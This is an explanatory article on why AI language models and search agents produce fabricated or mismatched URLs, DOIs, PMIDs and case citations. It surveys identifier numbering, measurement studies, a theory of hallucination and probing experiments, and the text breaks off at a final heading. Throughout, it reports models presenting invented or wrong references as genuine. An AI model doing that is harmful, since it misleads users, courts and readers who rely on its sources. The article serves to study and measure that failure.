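# Invented URLs, citations, case numbers and DOIs from AI models and search agents

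## What is a fabricated identifier, and how does it differ from other citation errors?

An identifier is a string of characters that points to one source. A web page has a URL, a journal article usually has a DOI, and a court decision has a docket number and often a case citation. People who ask an AI language model for a source generally want an identifier to find it with. Models often give either a fabricated identifier, which points to nothing that ever existed, or a mismatched identifier, which works but leads to a different source from the one the model described. Both kinds have ended up in published papers, and invented case citations have ended up in court, most famously in *Mata v. Avianca*.

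### Where the strings come from

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a few digits. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It generates DOIs the same way it generates sentences.

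Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text and keep adjusting its parameters (billions of internal numbers) so that it predicts the next token better. The model may store a string exactly if it appears thousands of times in that text, but it mostly retains just the general format of a string that appears only twice.

Post-training then turns the model that continues text into an assistant. The model first gets more practice at prediction, using examples of good answers. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

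The model has no catalogue of its own to consult, but a search tool supplies something like one. The model writes a query, ordinary software runs it, and the text of the results is added to the model's input, which may then contain the right DOI. But the model still generates its answer token by token, and it can reconstruct the identifier from memory and pattern instead of copying it. Reconstruction can produce the correct identifier, especially for famous papers, which is part of what makes it hard to spot.

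### How the identifiers work

A URL names a server and a path on that server. Whoever runs the server decides which paths exist, and a request for one that doesn't exist normally gets an error code, usually 404. A path often includes a date and some words from a headline.

A DOI (digital object identifier) consists of a prefix, a slash and a suffix. Under the rules in the DOI Foundation's *DOI Prefix*, the prefix is normally the number 10, a full stop and a code for the registrant, typically a publisher. The publisher chooses the suffix. A central register records the current web page for each DOI and forwards readers there, so a DOI can keep working after the publisher redesigns its website.

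Crossref, an agency where publishers register DOIs, gives 10.1006/jmbi.1998.2354 as an example in *Constructing your identifiers*. The prefix belongs to Academic Press, "jmbi" is a code for the journal, 1998 is the year the journal accepted the article, and 2354 is the article's place in the order of acceptance. According to Crossref, these details have no meaning in the DOI system, which only looks up the whole string. Anyone who knows the journal and the year can therefore write most of this DOI correctly without knowing the four digits that identify the article. Other publishers leave out the meaningful parts and number their DOIs sequentially.

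PubMed, the main index of biomedical articles, gives each record a number called a PMID. The National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed, says PMIDs have one to eight digits and that it never reuses them, and the University of Zurich's *PMID (PubMed Identifier)* notes that PubMed assigns them in sequence. The preprint repository arXiv also numbers papers in sequence, but restarts the sequence every month. Its identifiers have two digits for the year, two for the month, a full stop, and a serial number, which has had five digits since 2015.

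Courts use both docket numbers, which come from a court's own list of cases, and case citations, which give a published volume and page. *Goncalves Pontes v. Barr* (2019), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, has docket number 19-1053, where 19 is the year. Its citation is 938 F.3d 1, which means it starts on page 1 of volume 938 of the Federal Reporter, Third Series. A docket number means little without the name of the court, because one case can have different numbers in different courts. *Erika Jisela Yanez-Pena, Petitioner v. Merrick B. Garland, Attorney General* (2020) is No. 19-1208 in the U.S. Supreme Court and No. 19-60464 in the appeals court below.

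### Dense and sparse numbering

If a model gets the general format of an identifier right but invents the last few digits, the identifier may lead to an unrelated record or to nothing, depending on how many of the possible numbers the issuer has assigned.

On arXiv, identifiers are packed very tightly. The repository's own count, *Monthly Submissions* (2026), listed 2,980,812 submissions and 156 deleted articles on March 12, 2026, or about one deletion per 19,000 submissions, so a number that has been issued almost always opens something. Each month's numbering does stop before it reaches the maximum, though. One October 2026 paper, *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), has serial number 28,649 out of a possible 99,999, so a random five-digit number for that month might well match no paper. But a model has mostly seen real numbers, so the ones it invents presumably fall in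 the same range instead of being random.

PubMed looks similarly dense. In one run of 82 consecutive PMIDs from early 2026, at least 72 belong to an article. Case citations are dense for a different reason, since bound volumes have almost no empty stretches. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Darvin Daniel Perez-Sanchez v. U.S. Attorney General* (2019) begins at page 1148 of volume 935. An invented lower page number in that volume will usually fall in the middle of a different case.

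At the other extreme, an invented headline-style URL on a news site nearly always fails, because the site uses only a tiny fraction of a practically unlimited number of possible paths. DOI formats vary by publisher. Where the suffix ends in a running count, a wrong guess can easily match the DOI of another work with a nearby number.

A fabricated citation is more convincing when its DOI opens a real article on a similar subject than when the link is dead. *Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing* tested a review article written by ChatGPT-4, which cited a nonexistent paper on hormone-based fertility preservation for boys. The named authors do work in the field, and the DOI, 10.1002/pbc.22492, opens a different article that is also about fertility preservation.

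*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) found the same pattern among 100 citations that the detection company GPTZero flagged in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One citation credits five authors with a paper on efficient few-shot learning and gives an arXiv number from July 2021. The number is valid, but it belongs to *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods by other people. Ansari calls this identifier hijacking and codes it as the main fault in 4 of the 100 citations and as a secondary fault in 29.

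A fabricated URL and a mismatched PMID often result from the same act of reconstruction, and which error appears depends on the identifier scheme. A model that does exactly the same thing in both cases will therefore tend to produce fabrications in a test of URLs and mismatches in a test of PMIDs. For the same reason, checking whether a link opens works far better for URLs than for PubMed or arXiv numbers.

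### One request, five outcomes

Take a user who gives a title and asks for the DOI of that paper, and say the right answer is Crossref's example.

| Outcome | What the model answers | What the reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10.1006/jmbi.1998.2354 | The right article |
| Fabricated | The same string with four other final digits, which the publisher never issued | An error message |
| Mismatched | The same string with four other final digits, which the publisher gave to another article | A real article, probably from the same journal and year |
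| Stale | The article's page on a website that the publisher has since taken down | An error message, though the link once worked |
| Unsupported | The right DOI, plus a remark that the paper proves something it doesn't discuss | The right article, without the claim |

A stale link and a fabricated URL look the same to the person clicking. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguish the two by looking up each dead URL in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called a URL stale if the archive had a snapshot from any date, and hallucinated if it had none. The test is sensible but has a known flaw. The archive hasn't saved every page, so a real page that disappeared before it was archived counts as hallucinated. They describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds,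 but this error pushes the rates up, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The method also doesn't detect URLs that open the wrong page, because it counts them as live.

Whether a source exists is a separate question from whether it supports the claim it is cited for. *MuninAI* (2026), which presents an AI research assistant for small groups, credits an earlier system, CiteTracer, with separating the two. An unsupported citation can pass every bibliographic check because its reference details are correct, so somebody has to read the source to find the problem. A citation can also be both misidentified and unsupported, since a mismatched identifier often leads to a paper unrelated to the claim.

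The table leaves out one response, giving no DOI, which affects how to read the closest real measurement of the request. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for a BibTeX entry, a standard machine-readable reference. The DOI was right in 75.5% of cases, absent in 16.0%, and wrong in some way in about 8.5%. So at most about 8.5% of the entries had an invented DOI, even though about a quarter lacked a correct one. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact figures matter less than the difference made by counting missing DOIs separately from wrong ones.

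### A wrong detail, or nothing there

A reference also has a title, authors, a journal, a year and page numbers, and any of these can be wrong even when the paper is real. A reader with the right title and a bad DOI can still find the paper in about a minute, but no search will find a paper that was invented.

People made both kinds of mistake long before language models. *GhostCite* (2026) cites older studies that found misspelled authors, wrong years and some sources that didn't exist, as well as evidence that scholars copy references from each other without opening the original. So a citation that matches no database record doesn't prove AI use. To account for this, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) measures how many citations went unmatched before language models arrived and attributes only the later excess to the models.

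Many studies use "hallucination" for both wrong details and invented papers, which raises the rates they report. For *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*, Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024) collected 102 citations from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in the summer of 2023. Of the works cited, 76 existed and about a quarter did not. But they counted 76 of the DOIs, or about three-quarters, as hallucinated, because they included DOIs that open a different work. According to their table, 57 of the DOIs existed but only 22 were correct, so about 35, nearly half of those counted as hallucinated, led to the wrong work. Most of the papers that the 76 DOIs were supposed to identify were real.

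The same thing happens with newer models. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) put orthopaedic questions to ChatGPT-5 in February and March 2026 and checked 2,736 references against PubMed. They classed 7.13% as fabricated. Only 49.34% were correct in every detail, so a study that counted any error as a hallucination would have reported 51% from the same data. The PMID was the field most often wrong, with errors in 37.28% of references. Some PMIDs were off by a digit or so, and some belonged to another article in the same journal, as one would expect when PMIDs are so densely numbered. The 7.13% slightly overstates how many references were invented, because it includes real studies that PubMed doesn't index.

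Strict definitions also make the error rate grow with the number of details checked. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, 83.6% of individual fields were correct, but only 50.9% of entries were correct in every field. If errors were independent across eight or nine fields, only about a fifth of entries would have been fully correct. The real figure is higher because errors cluster. When a model picks up the wrong paper's record, it gets the authors, title and journal wrong together. Rao and Callison-Burch label such values "substituted" and reserve "fabricated" for values with no traceable source.

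There is still no agreed convention for separating fabricated citations from other citation errors. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) uses hallucination as an umbrella term for invented papers and wrong metadata, though it defines the two separately. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checkers, calls a citation hallucinated if no single real record matches all the essential fields, including the year and the URL or other identifier. Taken literally, this definition counts a real paper cited with a wrong DOI as a hallucination. The *Lancet* audit covered in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) used a much narrower definition. It called a reference fabricated only if no database contained the work, and treated a real work with the wrong identifier as an ordinary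 reference error. Percentages based on the *CiteAudit* and *Lancet* definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

Whether a citation is garbled or invented is partly a matter of judgment. Among Ansari's 100 is a reference to a real paper on testing language models' reasoning, with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes titles that nearly paraphrase real ones, so they seem familiar but match no record. *MagTrace* (2026), a project on the scientific literature of magnetism, checks separately whether the identifier resolves and whether the paper exists, so a dead DOI doesn't by itself count as a fabrication. It still left 41 of its 589 citations unscored because they gave only a title, and the nearest match was too similar to reject but too different to accept.

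## Why does a model write a plausible identifier instead of leaving it out?

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed theory of why language models make things up. Its DOI, 10.1038/s41586-026-10549-w, illustrates the problem. Most of the string follows a pattern that a model can learn from other papers in *Nature*, where this one appeared, but a few characters can't be worked out from anything the model could know about the paper.

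### A pattern with an arbitrary number inside

| Part | Meaning | Can a model work it out? |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1038 | The publisher's prefix | Yes, it is the same for every *Nature* article |
| s41586 | The journal (41586 is also its number on the publisher's website) | Yes, for the same reason |
| 026 | The year, 2026 | Usually |
| 10549 | The article number | No, except for a rough range |
| w | A final letter or digit | Probably not |

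The International DOI Foundation's *Numbering* (2017) uses the same prefix in a hypothetical DOI for the electronic version of *Nature*. The rest of the string has no meaning in the DOI system, but the model learns its regularities during training because they help it predict the next token.

These regularities don't fully determine a DOI. Kalai and colleagues cite another *Nature* article, on an AI benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, with the DOI 10.1038/s41586-025-09962-4 and the year 2026. A model that based the year in the DOI on the year in the citation would get it wrong. The article numbers seem to increase over time. One article from May 2021 has the number 03302, and the Kalai paper from April 2026 has 10549, or roughly 1,450 numbers a year. The publication date could therefore narrow the 100,000 possible five-digit numbers to one or two thousand, but the title, authors and subject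 don't narrow them any further.

The last character of a *Nature* DOI may be a check character, which a publisher can add to catch typing errors, though the DOI system doesn't use it. A model that guesses the number will probably get this character wrong too, so a bad guess should usually lead to a dead link, and only rarely to a different article.

Publishers differ in how much of a DOI a model can work out from the printed reference. Oxford University Press's 10.1093/ageing/29.1.57, one of the examples Crossref has collected, appears to stand for volume 29, issue 1, page 57 of a journal on ageing. A model that has the printed reference right can assemble this DOI correctly without having seen it. The University of Chicago Press's 10.1086/301055 uses a plain sequential number, so a model has to have memorised it.

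Crossref's *Constructing your DOIs* now discourages any pattern in DOIs and recommends random suffixes, partly because services and tools may otherwise try to predict DOIs that nobody has registered or ever will. Random suffixes wouldn't stop a language model from inventing a DOI, but the invented DOI would be less likely to resolve.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the theory, compares learning arbitrary facts to predicting pets' birthdays from their photos. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if it is given millions of labeled photos. If the photos are labeled with the pets' birthdays instead, no algorithm will do well on a new photo. Similarly, a model can learn which prefix a DOI should have, but the article number is as arbitrary as a birthday.

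### One token at a time

The probability that a model writes a particular DOI is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose someone asks for the DOI of an obscure *Nature* paper, and the model gives a 5% probability to answers like "I don't have the DOI" and 95% to answers that contain one (these numbers are invented). The 95% is spread over a thousand or more candidate DOIs, and the most probable of them might have 1%. An answer without a DOI is then more probable than any particular DOI, but the model still writes a DOI 19 times out of 20.

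Once a model has written "10.", it is very unlikely to break off and write that the rest of the DOI is unknown. People almost never do this partway through a DOI, so the training text has hardly any examples of it. The same is true of URLs after "https://". After "10.1038/s41586-026-", the most likely continuation is more digits, even if the model's probability is spread thinly over hundreds of different numbers. The finished string looks just like one that the model had memorised.

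Commitment to a half-written string explains why a model doesn't stop partway through an invented identifier, but not why it starts one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue against putting all the blame on this mechanism. They point out that people also speak one word at a time, and that their theory applies to any system that imitates the distribution of its training text, whether or not it works token by token. That seems right. In the example above, the problem was already present in the 95%, before the model wrote the first character of the DOI.

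Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to drop a bad identifier before the user sees it. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning helps a model recall correct facts that it almost never produces otherwise, partly because writing down related facts helps it reach the right one. But when the model made up facts while reasoning, its final answer was more often wrong. A wrong journal or year in the reasoning could presumably lead to a wrong DOI in the same way.

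### Writing is at least as hard as checking

The theory addresses why a model starts writing an identifier at all. To avoid ever writing anything false, a model would in effect have to be able to tell valid statements from false ones, so a model that can't do this will write some false statements. Telling them apart is an ordinary classification problem, and researchers have studied the errors in such problems for decades.

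Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts into a set V of |V| valid texts and a set E of |E| errors. The training text is all valid. The model assigns each text a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it assigns to errors.

They then turn the model into a checker. It accepts a text as valid if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The test for the checker is a mixture in which half the examples come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. Theorem 1 links the two tasks:

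error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is the share of this mixture that the checker gets wrong. When the model has no relevant information, the checker is about as accurate as random guessing, so the rate is near 50% and the doubled term is near 100%.

The ratio |V|/|E| corrects for cases where a blind guess has a fair chance of being right. A DOI question might have two valid responses, the right string and "I don't know", and 1,000 plausible wrong strings. The ratio is then 0.002, too small to matter. For a true-or-false question, the ratio would be large and the theorem would give no useful bound.

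The last term, δ (delta), measures calibration in a fairly weak sense. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all the texts the checker accepts and how often such texts occur in real, valid text.

The proof covers two kinds of checker mistake: accepting false texts and rejecting valid ones. Each false text that the checker accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the valid texts that the checker rejects account for, say, 30% of real text, a calibrated model must also put about 30% of its own output among the rejected texts. Each rejected text has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so valid texts can make up very little of that 30%, at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be errors.

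A model can avoid errors entirely by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting random training documents word for word. As the 2025 version of the paper notes, both kinds of model fail at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of text. The theorem allows for them through its δ term. The first, for example, gives all its probability to a sentence that makes up a tiny part of real text. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero. If δ isn't zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the accepted texts by a common factor, and rescaling the rest to match, would improve the model's predictions, and training isn't finished while such an easy improvement remains.

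### Facts that appear only once

For facts with no pattern behind them, the theory gives an actual number. It comes from Theorem 3, which covers questions that each have one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. "I don't know" also counts as a valid response. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once. |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ.

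In a hypothetical example, the training text gives a paper's title with its DOI in 100 million places. Famous papers account for many places each, but 20 million of the places are the only mention of their paper, so s is 0.20. With 1,000 plausible wrong DOIs per paper, 2/|E| is 0.002. The term with N, which allows for luck in sampling, is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model will then get the DOI wrong at least 18% of the time. The theorem also shows that a calibrated model can have an error rate of about 20% with these numbers, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

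The 20 million single mentions matter because they indicate how much is missing from the training text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the DOI mentions so far were one-offs, about a fifth of the next questions will probably concern papers whose DOI never appeared in the training text. The model doesn't necessarily get the 20 million wrong, since it may have memorised them all.

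If a paper's identifier never appeared in the training data, the model has no information about that identifier. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses this as the key step of its proof. Because the model's output can't depend on answers missing from its training data, the proof can treat the correct answers as if they were drawn after training. A calibrated model still answers these questions, and its output includes admissions of ignorance only as often as the training text does. Published reference lists may omit a DOI, but they hardly ever include a note that the writer couldn't remember it.

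Country capitals are at the other extreme. Every capital appears many times in the training text, so s is about zero and the bound sets no meaningful minimum on the error rate. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. The error rate is an average over questions, weighted by how often each appears in the training text, so it should be higher than 18% for somebody who asks mostly about obscure papers and lower for somebody who asks about famous ones.

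Experiments give the formula some support. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once, starting from about zero. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. This fits the formula, in which greater miscalibration (δ) lowers the minimum hallucination rate.

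Real models only partly meet the theorem's assumptions. It assumes error-free training data, but the web contains many wrong DOIs, which should raise the rate. It also requires the model to be calibrated, and it applies to the model before any later training. DOIs aren't quite random either, because article numbers rise with the date and are close together for neighbouring papers. This leaves fewer plausible wrong answers, but the bound is nearly the same with a thousand wrong answers as with a hundred thousand.

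The theory also doesn't obviously predict trouble with references, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Authors publicise their work, so a typical paper appears on a personal page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists. We would therefore expect few papers to appear only once, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum rate of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database does.

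CVs and personal pages may repeat a paper's title far more often than its DOI, and they probably repeat its PubMed number even less often. If so, the share that appear only once in training data could be low for papers and high for their identifiers.

Failed recall probably adds to the errors too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes facts that a model has stored but can't produce when asked. Models could sometimes recognise an answer among several options when they had failed to generate it. The seen-once bound doesn't cover these errors, because the model learned the fact from its training data.

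### "Give me five sources with links"

The wording of a request can make invented links more likely. A good answer to a general question may contain no links, but when a user asks for five sources with links, an answer with only three is visibly incomplete. An answer with five links, two of them invented, looks complete until someone clicks them. The examples of good answers that developers use in post-training presumably also include every item requested.

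Asking a model to fill in fields can lead it to invent details, even when it's allowed to leave them blank. In a small experiment reported in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics. The model had to return only structured records, with fields for the author, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages, and was told to leave a field empty if it was unsure. Of the 100 papers, 19 didn't exist.

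One of the invented references that Niimi prints, to a supposed 2023 paper on numerical tables, has authors, a title and a journal but no volume or page numbers. The model seems to have used its permission to skip fields but still made up the paper. The prompt did not allow it to return four papers instead of five. Niimi concludes that the required format effectively ruled out "I don't know".

A model may invent an answer even when the prompt explicitly allows it not to answer. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

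Models invent a larger share of their citations when the prompt adds conditions. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, which wrote 17,443 citations without search. Some prompts limited the publication years, some asked for the breadth of a survey, and some combined several demands. The share of citations that existed fell most steeply with the year limit and with the combination. The formatting stayed correct throughout, as one would expect if models find a citation's format easier to reproduce than its facts. The conditions themselves may not encourage invention, because a limit on years also rules out many of the papers that a model remembers best.

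Researchers have not fully established whether models fabricate citations because users ask for them, or whether citation-like strings appear in generated text regardless. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) leaves the question open.

### Models do remember many identifiers

Guessing an identifier can work because models have memorized a great many of them. *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines* (2023) had a model write URLs, without searching, for pages that might answer a question. These URLs led to better documents than existing retrieval methods found, although some had invalid syntax and some pointed to Wikipedia pages that don't exist. Nearly all were for Wikipedia, though, which is about the easiest site for this because the path of a Wikipedia URL is mostly the article's title, with almost no arbitrary part to remember.

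DOIs and PMIDs are a harder test, and the best models now do fairly well on it. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it, with a PMID or DOI. In runs from April and July 2026, 77.6% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers and 75.8% of GPT-5.5's named a real paper and gave at least one identifier that led to it. Small models recalled far less. The share was 0.9% for the smallest Qwen3 model (8 billion parameters) and 12.9% for the largest (235 billion).

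The test is easier than a user's request for the DOI of one particular paper, because any real paper with a working identifier counted. A model could name whichever paper it had memorized best. In 50 of the 69 passages, the printed reference was itself fabricated, so there was no original to find.

Across all 26 models, 12.0% of answers also gave the title of a real paper but no identifier that led to it. One answer had the exact title of a cardiovascular study and the PMID of a paper on orthodontics. When Topaz and colleagues accepted only PMIDs, the share of answers with a real paper and a correct identifier fell from 30.9% to 18.0%. Some of that drop may come from answers that gave a DOI and no PMID. But a PMID is probably also harder to recall, because it contains no journal code or year to help the model.

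With the two categories combined, the models supplied a correct identifier for about 72% of the real papers they named. At that rate, if errors were independent, a list of five real papers would have all five identifiers correct only about 19% of the time. Each single guess is still more likely to be right than wrong. A model that always left out the identifier would withhold many correct ones along with the wrong ones, and a user who has had working DOIs from a model before has some reason to want the next one.

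Whether a model recalls an identifier or invents one seems to depend largely on how often the paper appears in the training text. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes accurate recall and fabrication as opposite outcomes of the same learning process, depending on frequency. In Niimi's experiment, the generated details were nearly word-perfect for papers with more than about 1,000 citations. Citation counts only approximate how often a paper appears in the training text, and Niimi didn't ask for DOIs, so the threshold for identifiers could well be higher.

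### After pretraining

Theorem 1 applies only to the model that comes out of pretraining, so it doesn't rule out removing the errors in later training. A developer could teach the model to say "I don't know" far more often than people do in the training text. This would ruin its calibration in the sense of δ, but Kalai and colleagues accept that and think models should be poorly calibrated after alignment training. OpenAI also rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that a model can abstain.

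In the test by Topaz and colleagues, 24 of the 26 models declined fewer than 3% of the prompts, and most of those 24 never declined. The theorem can't explain why models so rarely decline. Kalai and colleagues blame scoring that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, but this argument about incentives is separate from the theorem and requires its own evidence.

Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest sign that the habit can change. It declined 52.1% of the prompts, saying that it couldn't supply reliable bibliographic details, while Claude Opus 4.6 was among the 24 models that hardly ever declined. But 21.3% of the references that Opus 4.8 did supply were fabricated, so it still answered some prompts it should have declined.

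## Does the model know that it is making the identifier up?

The answer depends on what "know" means. There is fairly good evidence that a model's internal activity differs between identifiers it remembers and ones it invents. The evidence that models can tell a user which is which when asked is mixed, and the evidence that they intend to mislead is weak. These claims need separate evidence because a model can contain a signal that has no effect on its answer, and it can admit under questioning that a reference is doubtful without having planned to deceive anyone.

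### Errors field by field

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed search for such a signal in citations. Nine models with public weights wrote computer-science references from memory, on 50 topics and in eight citation styles, with 5, 10 or 15 references per request, for a total of 12,000 references per model and 108,000 in all. Each reference had fields for the title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and DOI. A program looked the references up in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, and GPT-5.4-mini used web search to recheck any that didn't fully match. Two experts agreed with 93% of a sample of 200 labels.

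The table gives the percentage of correct entries for three of the models.

| Model | References per request | DOI | Title | Venue | Year | Authors | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 5 | 54.9 | 45.8 | 39.8 | 43.0 | 16.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 15 | 53.5 | 40.2 | 38.6 | 40.6 | 13.1 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 5 | 32.6 | 52.7 | 33.2 | 45.5 | 15.4 | 5.0 |
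| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 15 | 20.4 | 34.1 | 25.5 | 33.6 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 5 | 23.7 | 39.8 | 29.0 | 44.1 | 20.4 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 15 | 25.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 25.5 | 10.2 | 2.2 |

All nine models did worst on authors when asked for 15 references. Accuracy generally fell as the request grew, and within a list the first two references were the most reliable. Citation style made no measurable difference. The best current models recall far more than these small ones, but author lists are still often wrong. When the 26 models tested by Topaz and colleagues cited a real paper with a working identifier, they got the journal right 97.1% of the time and the author list only 51.7% of the time. The wrong lists typically had the right first author and invented coauthors.

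Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got more DOIs right than titles, which is odd because a model that gets a paper's title wrong should rarely get its DOI right. Chen and colleagues suggest that this model had memorised an unusually large number of exact identifiers. But they don't explain how they scored a reference with no DOI. If a blank counted as correct, a model that often left the field empty would look accurate.

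The lookup method could also inflate the figure. When a reference included a DOI, the program fetched the record that DOI opens. If the DOI belonged to a different paper, it would still match that record, and the title would be counted as the error. The web search may have corrected some of these cases. The problem is particularly likely in computer science, because arXiv DOIs are built from arXiv numbers, which are so densely packed that a wrong one is likely to belong to another paper.

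The DeepSeek model's results also look more like a scoring effect than memory. Its title accuracy fell by almost half between 5 and 15 references, while its DOI accuracy rose slightly. So 53.5% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of DOIs that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct remembers.

### What a probe can detect

Chen and colleagues looked for an internal signal by feeding Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct its own finished references and recording its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each of its 64 layers. They then trained probes on these hidden states. A probe is a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and outputs a probability, here the probability that the field is wrong.

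The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong entry a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Probes tested on the field they were trained on had AUCs of about 0.81 to 0.92, so the hidden states differ between right and wrong entries.

When Chen and colleagues tested each probe on the other fields, the AUCs dropped to between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to guessing, so a probe that detects wrong authors is useless for detecting wrong DOIs. If the model had one general signal for invented details, the probes should have worked across fields. They transferred noticeably better in a Mistral model, so the separation between fields may be specific to certain models.

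A single probe can still detect many kinds of invention if it is trained on examples of them. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on long answers full of names, dates and citations, including answers about landmark court cases. On Llama-3.3-70B, the basic probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also slightly adjusts the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, an alternative method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, reached 0.71. The labels were imperfect, since a human checker agreed with only 84% of a sample of 50.

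The Qwen probes don't show that the model knew it was inventing. They were tested on finished references that the model was reading back, so they can't establish what information was available before it wrote the first digit. They also did well at suspiciously early layers. The probe for years did best, with an AUC of 0.83, at layer 2 of 64, where the model has done little more than take in the tokens. Some years presumably appear in wrong references more often than others, and a probe can learn that without drawing on the model's memory. The probe for authors had an AUC of at least 0.89 at every layer up to its peak.

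Obeso and colleagues also found that probes trained on one model could detect hallucinations in text written by other models. They interpret this as evidence that the probes capture something fundamental about hallucination. It also suggests that a probe measures whether a name or string is unfamiliar, regardless of which model wrote it. Such a measure is useful for catching fabrications, but it doesn't show that a model keeps a record of having fabricated something.

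### Turning neurons up and down

Chen and colleagues changed the signal to test whether it causes errors or only accompanies them. For each field, they picked the neurons (individual units inside the model's layers) whose activity most reliably predicted errors. They picked 224 for titles and 30 for DOIs, out of about 1.77 million neurons. They had the model write new references with these neurons switched off or with their activity multiplied by four. For each set of neurons, the table shows the percentage correct in the field whose errors they predicted.

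| Field | Unchanged model | Neurons off | Neurons at four times | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Amplifying the neurons lowered accuracy in every field, so they clearly matter, but it is less clear whether they specifically produce fabrications. Amplifying the title neurons also cut author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks like general damage to the model's recall. Amplifying the DOI neurons, however, lowered only DOI accuracy.

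Switching the neurons off is the more interesting test, but the results are weak. Compared with the unchanged model, accuracy rose by about six points for titles and authors and fell for years and venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, and the gain for DOIs was less than one reference. Chen and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with random neurons, where four of the five fields were more accurate, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). The experiment also measured only accuracy, and a model that gets more DOIs right isn't necessarily better at leaving out the ones it doesn't know.

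### Deciding whether to answer

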